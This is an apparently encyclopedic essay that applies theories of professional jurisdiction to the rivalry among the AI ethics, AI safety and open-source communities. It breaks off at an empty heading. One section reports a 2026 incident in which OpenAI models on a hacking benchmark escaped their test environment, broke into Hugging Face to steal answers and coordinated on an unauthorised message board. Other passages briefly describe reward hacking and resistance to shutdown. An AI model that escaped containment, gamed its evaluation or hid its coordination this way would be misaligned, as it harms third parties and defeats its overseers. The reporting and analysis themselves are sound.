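# The contest for authority over AI risk among AI ethics, AI safety and open-source communities

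## What does it mean for experts to compete for jurisdiction?

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its risks matter most, how to measure them and who has the standing to tell governments what to do. Three groups are most prominent in that disagreement. Researchers and advocates in the AI ethics community study the harms that AI systems do now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation, and who is accountable for them. The AI safety community studies how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, through either failure or misuse, and how to prevent it. Developers, companies and advocates in the open-source AI community believe that anyone should be free to download, study and modify AI models, and many of them think the main danger is a few firms or governments controlling the technology.

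Members of each group claim to recognise a kind of danger that others miss and to know roughly what to do about it. When others accept such a claim, sociologists say the group has jurisdiction, meaning the right to define and treat that kind of problem. They developed the idea by studying doctors, lawyers, accountants, clergy and librarians. No published study appears to apply it to all three AI groups together, so the comparisons with AI are analogies rather than findings.

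### Abbott's system of professions

Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) treats the professions of England, France and America over two centuries as a single system, in which one group's gain is often a neighbouring group's loss. Sociologists had previously studied professions one at a time, asking whether each had a school, an association, examinations, a licence and a code of ethics. In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, a talk to librarians, Abbott (1998) compared this older view to an escalator that carries every patient occupation up to the level of law and medicine, and said that in fact there was only pushing and shoving. Early in the twentieth century, American psychiatrists left the mental hospitals and took outpatients away from neurologists. The clergy helped to create social work, but social workers then rejected them as amateurs. Lawyers and accountants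 fought over who could advise clients on the new income tax, and neither side won.

Experts compete over work, and Abbott divides professional work into three acts. Diagnosis sorts a confused situation into a category that the profession's knowledge covers. Treatment prescribes what to do about it. Inference is the reasoning that connects diagnosis to treatment when the connection is not obvious. Outsiders or machines can do the work from a manual if it needs almost no inference, but a profession whose work is all inference has trouble showing that its treatments are effective.

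Suppose a company trains a model that can write working code for breaking into computers. An AI ethics researcher might diagnose a failure of accountability, infer from past incidents who will bear the losses, and prescribe audits and legal liability. An AI safety researcher might diagnose a dangerous capability, infer from test results what a stronger successor could do, and prescribe more testing and tighter security before release. An open-source developer might diagnose the problem as one company having sole control of a tool that defenders also need. The developer might then reason from the history of software security, where outsiders often find the flaws, and prescribe publishing the model.

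Many occupations defend their areas of work, but in Abbott's definition only professions expand by "using abstract knowledge to annex new areas". The 2019 review *The system of professions* singles out this passage as the core of the theory. Psychiatrists, for example, can apply their concept of disorder in the courtroom as well as the asylum, whereas a plumber's skill is limited to pipes. The AI groups also have concepts that they can apply to new areas. Accountability applies to chatbots as well as hiring tools. Misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, applies to game-playing programs and to machines that nobody has yet built. Openness first referred to program code and now also covers the numerical parameters of trained models.

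Groups press their claims in the workplace, in public opinion and in law. Nnona (2006), in *Situating Multidisciplinary Practice Within Social History*, followed the contest through all three in a study of American accountants who wanted to offer legal services in joint firms with lawyers. Challengers usually start in the workplace, because they can move quietly there and pick up work that the established profession neglects. English physicians, for example, concentrated on the middle and upper classes, while surgeons and apothecaries built their practices among everybody else. The established profession tends to accuse challengers of quackery. Next, the challengers try to persuade the public that their way of thinking suits the problem better, and this appeal works best when it matches what the public already admires. Finally, they ask legislators, courts or agencies for a licence, a monopoly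 or approval for public payment. Psychologists began by giving mental tests, then argued in the universities for a larger role in diagnosis and treatment, and eventually gained official recognition as independent providers.

The accountants' campaign ended without either side winning the argument about joint practice with lawyers. A commission of the American Bar Association recommended in July 2000 that lawyers be free to share fees with other professions. The association's House of Delegates rejected the idea the same month, but state bar committees kept debating it. The collapse of Enron in late 2001 and further accounting scandals in 2002 then damaged the accountants' credibility, and, as Nnona recounts, the bar authorities' activity tapered off. Events outside the argument had changed what people thought of one side, and an accident with an AI system could plausibly do the same to any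 of the three groups.

A contest ends, at least for a time, in a settlement, which divides or assigns jurisdiction among the rivals. Abbott distinguishes six kinds. The right-hand column below gives invented AI examples, some involving frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time).

| Settlement | Who does what | An invented AI case |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | One group alone defines and treats the problem | Only certified safety evaluators may approve a frontier model |
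| Subordination | One group works under another's supervision | Auditors check for discrimination from a list that safety evaluators write |
| Division of labour | Groups take separate parts of a problem, and each part depends on the others | One agency handles discrimination by AI systems and another handles catastrophic misuse |
| Intellectual control | One group keeps authority over the knowledge while others practise | University researchers set the test methods and company staff run the tests |
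| Advisory control | One group may interpret or comment on decisions that another group makes | Open-source developers review a draft rule on model releases |
| Division by client | Groups do similar work for different customers | One group advises large AI companies and another advises city governments |

Nursing is the usual example of subordination, but that outcome was not inevitable. Nnona points out that Florence Nightingale envisaged a profession independent of doctors, with administrative oversight of the hospital and the treatment of disease.

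In 2005 Abbott extended the theory to the places where professions find allies, such as politics and universities. Each has its own contests, actors and positions, and he called each an ecology. Ecologies are linked by hinges and avatars. A hinge is an issue or strategy that works in two ecologies at once. His main examples were nineteenth-century medical licensing laws in New York and England, which had to serve some purpose in politics as well as in medicine. An avatar is a copy or colony of an actor from one ecology that its backers try to establish in another, and his examples were computer science and clinical psychology as university disciplines. *Ecologies of Boundaries* (2018), a conference paper that joins this framework to research on symbolic boundaries, treats it as emblematic of a revival of ecological thinking about professions. The framework is useful for studying AI, where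 a bill on frontier models passes only if legislators gain something from it, which need not be what the experts who proposed it intended. Similarly, a university centre for AI ethics or AI safety has to meet academic standards of hiring and publication as well as satisfy the community that wanted it.

### Gieryn's boundary work

Experts also compete by arguing over who counts as an expert. Thomas Gieryn named this practice "boundary-work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). Philosophers such as Karl Popper had looked for the property that separates science from everything else. Gieryn instead asked how scientists draw that line in public when money, teaching posts or trust depend on it. The term now covers other fields too, and refers to argument that marks some people or claims as expert and others as not.

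His most detailed example is John Tyndall (1820–1893), who lectured at the Royal Institution in London when British scientists had few jobs and poor laboratories. Tyndall faced two obstacles, the churches and the engineers. The churches had authority over how people explained natural events and strongly influenced education. Engineers had produced the steam engine and the telegraph, and many Britons thought science had contributed little to either.

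Tyndall described science as useful and empirical when he set it against religion, and as theoretical and pure when he set it against engineering. British governments of the time responded to cattle plague and cholera with national days of prayer, and Tyndall backed a proposal to test whether prayer worked. The nation would pray for the patients of one hospital, and observers would compare death rates before and after. Nobody ran the experiment, but the proposal caused a furious row. On engineering, he told a Glasgow audience that brewers had learned from experience what conditions led to success but not why, and so could not explain why a batch went sour. When people asked what use science was, he asked them the practical value of Homer's *Iliad*.

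Gieryn calls this use of boundary work "expansion", meaning a bid for authority that other groups hold. Such bids did not always succeed. Tyndall began advising the Board of Trade on lighthouses in 1866, but the board preferred its engineers' advice, and he resigned in protest in 1882. Science did well in the longer run. By 1914, public funding for civil research had reached £2 million, or 3.6 per cent of civil spending. Gieryn thinks the rhetoric helped, but his evidence doesn't separate its effect from that of other possible causes, such as industrial demand for chemists.

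Boundary work against rivals who already pass as members of the field is now usually called "expulsion", though Gieryn called it "monopolization" in 1983. Phrenologists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh claimed to read character from bumps on the skull, and until about 1820 the public regarded their leaders as scientists. The city's anatomists accused them of having religious ambitions, offering vague theories and appealing to the public instead of to experts. George Combe, the leading phrenologist, urged his audiences to observe nature for themselves and cast himself as a new Galileo. Combe lost the dispute. He failed to get the chair of logic at the university, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science refused him a phrenological section.

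Boundary work can also protect a group's autonomy. In 1982 the Reagan administration worried that open science was helping the Soviet military, and the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optics conference in San Diego. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that basic university research accounted for very little of the leakage, and blamed equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. But in the same report, the panel reminded legislators that American technology rests on basic research. Gieryn observes that the panel drew a sharp line between basic and applied science when it wanted freedom from control, and blurred that line when it wanted money. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, face a similar question about how responsible they are for what strangers do with their work. Later research applied the idea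 of boundary work to government. The science-studies site STS Infrastructures cites work from 1990 on how scientists who advise regulators separate political tasks from scientific ones.

Gieryn warns against reading all this as hypocrisy. Science is both pure and applied, so Tyndall could stress either side in good faith, and his interests guided only the choice. *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (Gieryn, 1998) examines further disputes, including those over cold fusion and organic farming, and finds no stable criteria that separate science from non-science in every case. This does not make all claims equally good. Phrenology was false, and the philosopher William Hamilton had measurements against it. Combe held that the cerebellum governed sexual activity and was larger in men, but Hamilton found it larger in women. An account of how the anatomists kept phrenologists out of the lecture halls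 helps explain who got a hearing, but it cannot settle who was right. The same is true of accounts of the contest over AI risk.

### Cooperation without agreement

Rival groups sometimes work together while still disagreeing about what the work is for. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer described in 1989 how this happened at a zoology museum in Berkeley, California, in the early twentieth century. Its scientists depended on amateur collectors, trappers, a wealthy patron and university administrators, who had different reasons for their interest in the animal specimens. The specimens, along with maps and standard forms for recording finds, helped these groups cooperate. Star and Griesemer called such things boundary objects because they were flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but consistent enough for everyone to recognise as the same thing.

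AI has several possible boundary objects. A public report on a model's tests, for example, could serve an ethics researcher looking for biased outputs, a safety researcher looking for dangerous capabilities and a developer deciding whether to build on the model. None of them would have to accept the others' ranking of risks. But a boundary object only lets people keep working without settling who is in charge, and that question can return as soon as a law has to name the person who writes the report.

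### How well the comparison fits

None of the three groups is licensed. No law reserves the study of AI risk for people with a particular training, and no board can strike a member off. By the old checklist, the groups would therefore not count as professions. The lack of licensing matters less in Abbott's account, because he held that no amount of licensing protects an occupation when new knowledge transforms its work or others take parts of it away. He treats professions and so-called semi-professions alike, as expert occupations looking for work to do.

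Of the three communities, open-source AI least resembles a profession. It is partly a movement, whose members share a conviction about how people should make and distribute software, and partly an industry, whose firms may release a model for free in order to sell something else. A profession defends its own members' right to do certain work, whereas open-source advocates mostly argue that everybody should have that right, which is close to claiming that nobody should hold jurisdiction. The closest match in the literature may be Abbott's "federated profession", which Cox and Corrall's *Evolving academic library specialties* explains as a loose collection of subgroups that do rather different work but share a common orientation. Such a group is unlikely ever to restrict entry by law, but it can respond quickly to change. The term describes librarians, and it also fits the AI ethics and AI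 safety communities tolerably well, since both contain advocates as well as researchers.

A more serious difficulty is that much of the expertise does not belong to the experts. Abbott noted that it can also reside in things, such as legal forms and calculating machines, and in organisations, such as hospitals and large law firms. He thought organisations the greater threat to professionals, because they can take on work too complex for individuals and because outsiders often control them. The companies that build frontier models own the computers, the models and most of the records of how people use them, and they employ many of the specialists who study the risks. A contest among three groups of experts therefore leaves out a party that may be stronger than any of them. (Whether the companies have captured the experts, or use safety rules to shut out competitors, is a further question.)

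Nnona, following Abbott, argues that jurisdictions built on an activity last longer than those built on an object, because an object can change or vanish. His example is the computer, which gave information scientists a weaker claim than one might expect. By that reasoning, an expert whose authority rests on "frontier models" has an insecure claim, since one year's frontier models are ordinary the next. Authority based on testing systems for discrimination, or for the ability to help with a weapon, should last longer because testing is an activity.

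Doctors and lawyers also have clients, who can see after a while whether the patient recovered or the case was won. Experts on AI risk have no clients in this sense. They advise the public, legislators and companies, often without being asked. Researchers who study present harms can at least identify people who have suffered them, but those who work to prevent human extinction cannot show that they have succeeded. If no catastrophe happens, nobody can tell whether they prevented it or it was never coming. This is an extreme form of the problem of too much inference, and it probably means that the safety community has to support its claim more with argument and reputation and less with results.

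Even where Abbott's theory fits, it has limits. Cox and Corrall suspect that his preoccupation with competition reflects the 1980s, and note that in his framework talk of collaboration usually counts as a disguised bid for territory. A reader who starts from jurisdiction will see rivalry even between people who merely study different things. The theory also has many variables and no formula for weighting them, so according to *The system of professions* it can indicate where a contest will break out but not who will win.

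Gil Eyal proposed an alternative in 2013 that avoids some of these problems. He separated experts, the people who claim a problem, from expertise, the network of people, devices, concepts and institutions needed to deal with it. He argued that competition between professions explains little of the steep rise in autism diagnoses. The diagnosis stayed rare until American states stopped placing children with intellectual disabilities in large institutions. Parents, who now raised these children at home, then joined psychologists and therapists in a new network with its own treatments and ways of seeing the condition. The parents were indispensable even though they had no professional standing. The network grew strong by sharing its methods with outsiders, whom Abbott's professions exclude to protect their position.

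Applying Eyal's approach to AI means asking what is needed to establish whether a model is dangerous. This takes access to the model, computing power, a test that measures the right thing, reports from people the system has harmed, and an official with the power to act on the result. None of the three communities has all of these. The open-source community supplies models whose internals outsiders can examine, ethics researchers have ties to the people affected, and safety researchers build many of the tests for catastrophic capabilities. AI companies can refuse access to nearly everything else.

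## Who are the three groups, and what does each claim to know?

The three communities began with different kinds of evidence. AI ethics researchers measured what existing systems did to people. AI safety researchers reasoned about systems that nobody had built yet, while open-source developers drew on decades of experience sharing software.

### The AI ethics community

In the 2010s, American courts, employers and lenders increasingly used software to help them judge people, and researchers in computer science, law and sociology began to ask whether the resulting judgments were fair. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in 2014. It led to an annual conference, now called FAccT, which began in 2018. Much of the AI ethics community's work also comes from independent institutes, such as Data & Society and the AI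 Now Institute in New York, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded in 2021.

An early dispute concerned COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict which defendants would commit further crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in a Florida county who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated black people high risk almost twice as often as white people. The program's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Both claims were correct, and researchers soon proved that these two kinds of fairness tend to conflict when groups reoffend at different rates.

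Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 people in group A will reoffend, and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. A program that predicts reoffending flags 70 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 70 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend. In group A it wrongly flags 150 of the 500 people who would not reoffend, or 30 per cent. In group B it wrongly flags 60 of 800, or 7.5 per cent. Someone has to decide which of these rates should be equal. That is a question of justice as well as statistics, and ethics researchers claim to understand both.

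The community's best-known method is the outside audit, modelled on *Gender Shades* (2018) by Joy Buolamwini and Gebru. They ran photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries through commercial gender-classification programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, all three companies had released new versions with much smaller gaps. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had left out, misclassified more than a fifth of darker-skinned women. The comparison is decent evidence that the audit changed the products, though it doesn't address whether the police should use face analysis at all.

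*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Gebru and colleagues, extended the community's concerns to large language models. Gebru left Google in a dispute over the paper. It argued that bigger models used more energy and money, and that their developers could not properly check the vast amounts of web text used to train them, which over-represented powerful people's views. It compared such a model to a parrot because the model strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning, and leaves readers to supply the meaning. The comparison looks weak now that models can find unknown flaws in software and exploit them, but the arguments about resource use, data and accountability do not depend on it.

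### The AI safety community

The fear that machines might escape human control is almost as old as computing. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that more capable machines would bring "the dominance of the machine" nearer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, built a research programme on that fear. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to hasten superhuman AI, but he soon decided that such a machine would be dangerous by default. In a 2008 book chapter, he argued that people imagine an AI as a sort of human, but that the range of possible minds is enormous and most would have no reason to care about people. From 2009 he and his readers developed these ideas on the forum LessWrong.

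Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, reached a much wider audience with *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued first that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable machine could have almost any goal, including a stupid one. Second, he argued that some things, such as acquiring resources and not being switched off, are useful for almost any goal, so machines with different goals would tend to pursue them. In his famous example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips destroys humanity, without malice, in the course of making more of them. The argument depends heavily on whether developers would build something so single-minded and then fail to correct it, which nobody could test in 2014.

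*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gave machine-learning researchers safety problems they could test. It describes a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or try a wet mop on an electrical socket. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might cover the mess up. This is an example of "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. The paper also covers how people could supervise a robot they have no time to watch, and how a robot trained in an office would cope on a factory floor. None of these problems requires superintelligence, which helped bring AI safety into mainstream computer science.

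Much of AI safety's early money and many of its recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Safety researchers now work at AI companies, in government institutes and in independent testing organisations such as METR, and their views differ. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but McLean found more opposition to such views than expected.

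### How the safety community builds shared knowledge

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) began studying the safety community in 2022. Ahmed had met its members for years as a graduate student at Berkeley, and thought of them as a close-knit group on the edge of the field. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had expected the cryptocurrency fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, to increase their influence. The team therefore started with recipients of grants from his philanthropic Future Fund.

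The resulting article, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in *First Monday* in 2024, describes AI safety as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. It examines the community's online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed described more fully how people join in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink. She said most had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy. They read the same few books, including *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and looked for places where they could discuss the ideas without embarrassment. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours told them that AI safety was important, tractable and neglected, and listed jobs in it. Researchers posted their work on forums without peer review,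 and others built on it very quickly because many of them thought time was short.

Forecasts and prizes also helped members decide what to believe. In 2022 the Future Fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that would inform its assumptions about the future of AI, or that a panel of forecasters with good track records found informative. Bankman-Fried's exchange went bankrupt before the competition closed, and the organisers said the prizes would very probably go unpaid. The offer suggests that the community was open to outside criticism, although the fund still chose the questions.

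Forums, job boards and prizes train newcomers to AI safety, circulate results and show people which problems carry prestige, which is some of what schools and journals do for an established profession. Ahmed's group explains well how members come to share assumptions, but it did not set out to test whether those assumptions are true. It also made no comparable study of AI ethics, which has its own conferences, funders and required reading, so its article is not evidence that safety researchers are unusually insular. However, Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that they may have left behind some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

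The study comes more or less from the AI ethics side of the contest. Jenna Burrell, who edited the *First Monday* issue with Jacob Metcalf, accepted "AI ethics" as a fair label for her community and told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's papers. Ahmed, who used to work at the AI Now Institute, does not use the label for herself. She is critical of the safety community, but said that most of the people she interviewed were very earnest.

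### The open-source AI community

Open-source AI inherited its principles from the free-software movement. Richard Stallman, a programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started the movement in 1983 because he objected to programs that users could not inspect or change. He held that everyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, study and change it, pass on copies and distribute improved versions. In 1998 some programmers adopted the name "open source", which they hoped would put off fewer businesses, and founded the Open Source Initiative to decide which licences qualified. Besides a moral argument, they made a practical one, that more people reading the code would find more of its faults.

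OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 challenged these principles, because customers could use the language model only through OpenAI's own service. Volunteers on the chat platform Discord, who called themselves EleutherAI, set out to make an equivalent that anyone could download. By early 2022 they had released about 800 gigabytes of training text and a model with 20 billion parameters. Some of them wanted to give safety researchers something to study. One directory, *In-person AI safety communities*, still lists the group's main focus as AI safety, and Connor Leahy, one of its founders, later campaigned against building superintelligence.

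Three French entrepreneurs started Hugging Face in New York in 2016 to make a chatbot for teenagers, and it became the main website for sharing models and datasets. It also coordinated more than 1,000 researchers in building BLOOM, an open multilingual model released in 2022. Its staff include Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots".

Meta took open-weight models to a much larger public with Llama. In February 2023 the company offered the first version only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked the weights within about a week. That July, Meta released Llama 2 for both research and commercial use and called it open source. The licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission, and it limited how anyone could use the model's output to improve rival models. Because of these restrictions, Llama 2 did not meet the Open Source Initiative's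 standards for open source.

The open-source community wants models to be open but disagrees about what openness requires. The Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must publish the parameters and the code for training and running it. The developer must also describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but need not publish the data itself. Some free-software advocates thought this too lenient, because nobody can fully study a model without its data. The drafters worried that a stricter rule would exclude models trained on data that developers cannot legally share, such as medical records. Meta rejected the definition for a different reason, saying that no single one could fit AI.

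### Three diagnoses

The table compares the communities using Abbott's categories of diagnosis, inference and treatment. The comparison is again an analogy, and it simplifies, since some members of each community would dispute how the table describes them.

| Community | What it diagnoses | How it reasons | What it prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | Companies and public bodies harm people with AI and escape responsibility | From audits, documented cases and the history of discrimination | Audits, legal liability, a say for those affected, and bans on some uses |
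| AI safety | Developers cannot reliably control capable models or prevent their catastrophic misuse | From experiments on current models, forecasts and arguments about stronger ones | Tests for dangerous capabilities, research on control, tighter security, and limits on development |
| Open-source AI | A few companies control a technology on which everyone depends | From the record of open software and the experience of using open models | Publication of models, code and data, with legal protection for those who share them |

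Each way of reasoning has its own weakness. Past cases are a poor guide to harms that have never happened, and experiments on today's models may not predict how stronger ones will behave. The analogy with software is also imperfect. A programmer can read source code and correct a fault, but nobody can yet read a model's billions of parameters that way. A developer also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

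### The dispute over the word "safety"

AI ethics researchers also try to make AI safe, in the ordinary sense of the word. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, think the field should adopt that sense. They define a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. An audit of a hiring program would qualify, and so would research on preventing an AI takeover. They acknowledge that many safety researchers use the term more narrowly, to mean either preventing catastrophes or a branch of safety engineering. But they argue that the broad concept would be the most useful because it would let people judge each project on its merits. A funder still could not use it to decide how to weigh a small chance of disaster against an injustice that is certain, which is what the communities disagree about.

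Safety engineers have used the word "safety" the longest, and they call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from this definition and argue that the meaning of "safety" has since broadened, as psychologists say the meaning of "bullying" has. Bullying once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child, and later came to include shunning a colleague at work. "AI safety" has likewise expanded to cover new kinds of harm, namely systemic injustice and existential risk, and milder harms, such as low mood after using a chatbot.

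On this account, neither the ethics nor the safety community has the older claim to the word "safety". The case is more convincing for injustice than for extinction, because extinction is about as severe a harm to human health as there could be. Fearnley and Habli answer that existential risk also covers the loss of human autonomy and purpose, which engineers did not traditionally assess. They think the wider meaning is useful because developers now have to specify which harms they have dealt with and for whom, but that it also leads to quarrels between disciplines. After the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

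Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, advised people worried about present harms to refuse the word "safety" altogether. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, had just said that AI safety should cover threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity as a whole. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) called this broader definition both smart politics and a trap. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. In the 1940s the Truman administration described protecting black Americans from white mobs as a right to safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, that made lawful violence look legitimate, and reformers ended up modernising the police instead of challenging what they did. Chen feared that "safe AI" would similarly leave activists checking audits and risk reports while companies went on extracting data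 and weakening workers' power.

Chen's evidence is a historical analogy, and in November 2023 the new AI safety institutions had hardly begun work. His argument also counts against part of his own community, since many ethics researchers are best at auditing. But it does explain why Harding and Kirk-Giannini's offer might not appeal to everyone it is meant to include, since the better-funded group might still set the agenda under a shared name.

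### One incident, three accounts

In July 2026, members of all three communities commented on an incident in which OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. Their test environment had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an intermediate server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and moved through OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers.

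Hugging Face's staff noticed the intrusion but didn't know who was behind it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the attacker got in through a malicious dataset and that the attack log held more than 17,000 events. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible. In August, METR published an independent review, which was the source of the headline figure in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR also found that about 1,200 agents had swapped more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

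Ethics researchers objected to the idea that the models had gone rogue. Gebru wrote that she would have expected someone to go to prison, and that talk of "model capabilities" had drawn attention away from what OpenAI did (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, said in the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that OpenAI had neglected basic engineering that "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She also said that stories about autonomous models excused the company while advertising its product.

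Safety researchers asked why the models had behaved as they did. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, that they had found an unexpected way to pursue the goal OpenAI gave them, a case of the reward hacking that *Concrete Problems* had described ten years earlier. He saw no sign that the models had tried to mislead anyone, but he was speaking a month before METR described the message board. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a safety organisation, said that newer models cheat and break rules more often. METR proposed that outsiders look for the causes of such behaviour in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. They could search the training records for similar episodes, or remove part of the data and see whether the behaviour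 changes.

Khlaaf may well be right that a better-isolated test would have kept the models in. But containment does not explain why they tried to get out, and the next developer to make a mistake will need to know why. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. Some safety advocates already talk about responsibility much as Gebru does. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container, and said the public would demand accountability.

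Open-source developers drew their lesson from Hugging Face's investigation of the attack. Its staff first asked commercial frontier models to analyse the attack, but the providers' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked the requests. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. The programmer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, considered this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that AI safety would be solved "in the open" and not by one company working in secret.

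The episode shows that defenders benefit from a capable model they can run themselves. It is much weaker evidence for releasing frontier models openly, since attackers could download them too. Hugging Face also said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI's remedy was to admit Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. OpenAI therefore decides who counts as a defender, whereas Delangue wanted broad access for "every defender, everywhere".

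## How separate are the groups, and what do other AI researchers think?

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses research papers to estimate how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. Papers record who works with whom, which makes them a steadier measure than public arguments like the one over the Hugging Face incident, which can make rival communities look further apart than they are.

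### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Most of the conferences were large meetings on machine learning or language processing, and three, including FAccT, specialised in ethics or safety. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. In a trial on 225 papers that they had sorted by hand, the keywords found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but also matched many irrelevant ones. They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to screen titles and abstracts and discard papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442. Two people checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with more than 90 per cent of them.

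The keywords also determined each paper's label. A paper with only safety keywords counted as pure safety, one with only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and one with both as mixed. Only 9.5 per cent of papers were mixed, and the rest split almost evenly between pure safety and pure ethics. Authors were labelled in the same way, based on their papers.

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves, measured here as the share of co-author links that join two people with the same label. It was 83.1 per cent overall, but only 73.5 per cent for safety and 68.2 per cent for ethics, because a link between the two communities counts against both but only once in the total. For every 100 links between the communities, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to label, roughly half of all links would have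 been between the communities, so the separation is real. However, these percentages are consistent only if every author counted belongs to one side or the other. Since 51 per cent of the authors in the network had a mixed record, the calculation must have either dropped them or assigned them to a side. The 83.1 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how many people work on both subjects.

A few prolific authors connect nearly everybody in the co-authorship network of safety and ethics researchers, whatever their subject. Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields and found that the best-connected 5 per cent of authors were on 88.1 per cent of them. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of brokers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent, so the divide between the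 fields adds little to the network's dependence on these authors.

Removing the 200 best-connected authors raised homophily to 89.7 per cent, which suggests that prolific researchers collaborate across the divide more than others do. The paper also describes the remaining connections as extremely fragile and says they decay much faster than chance would predict, but its own figures suggest the opposite. After those removals, the share of chains that ran through the top 5 per cent fell to 50.8 per cent. It fell slightly further, to 47.5 per cent, when the labels were shuffled, and to 18.3 per cent when the links were random.

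The safety and ethics communities are not very far apart. 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected by chance. Ethics researchers were slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers, as only 15.0 per cent of ethics–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps.

The study covers only conference papers, so it leaves out preprints, journals and online forums, where safety researchers publish much of their work. It also drops the 78 per cent of authors who had only one paper in the collection. The keywords are crude. "Explainability" is on the safety list, so a paper about explaining refused loans could count as safety research. Because the study has no open-source group, it can't show whether open-source developers work more with one community than the other.

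### Two camps or many?

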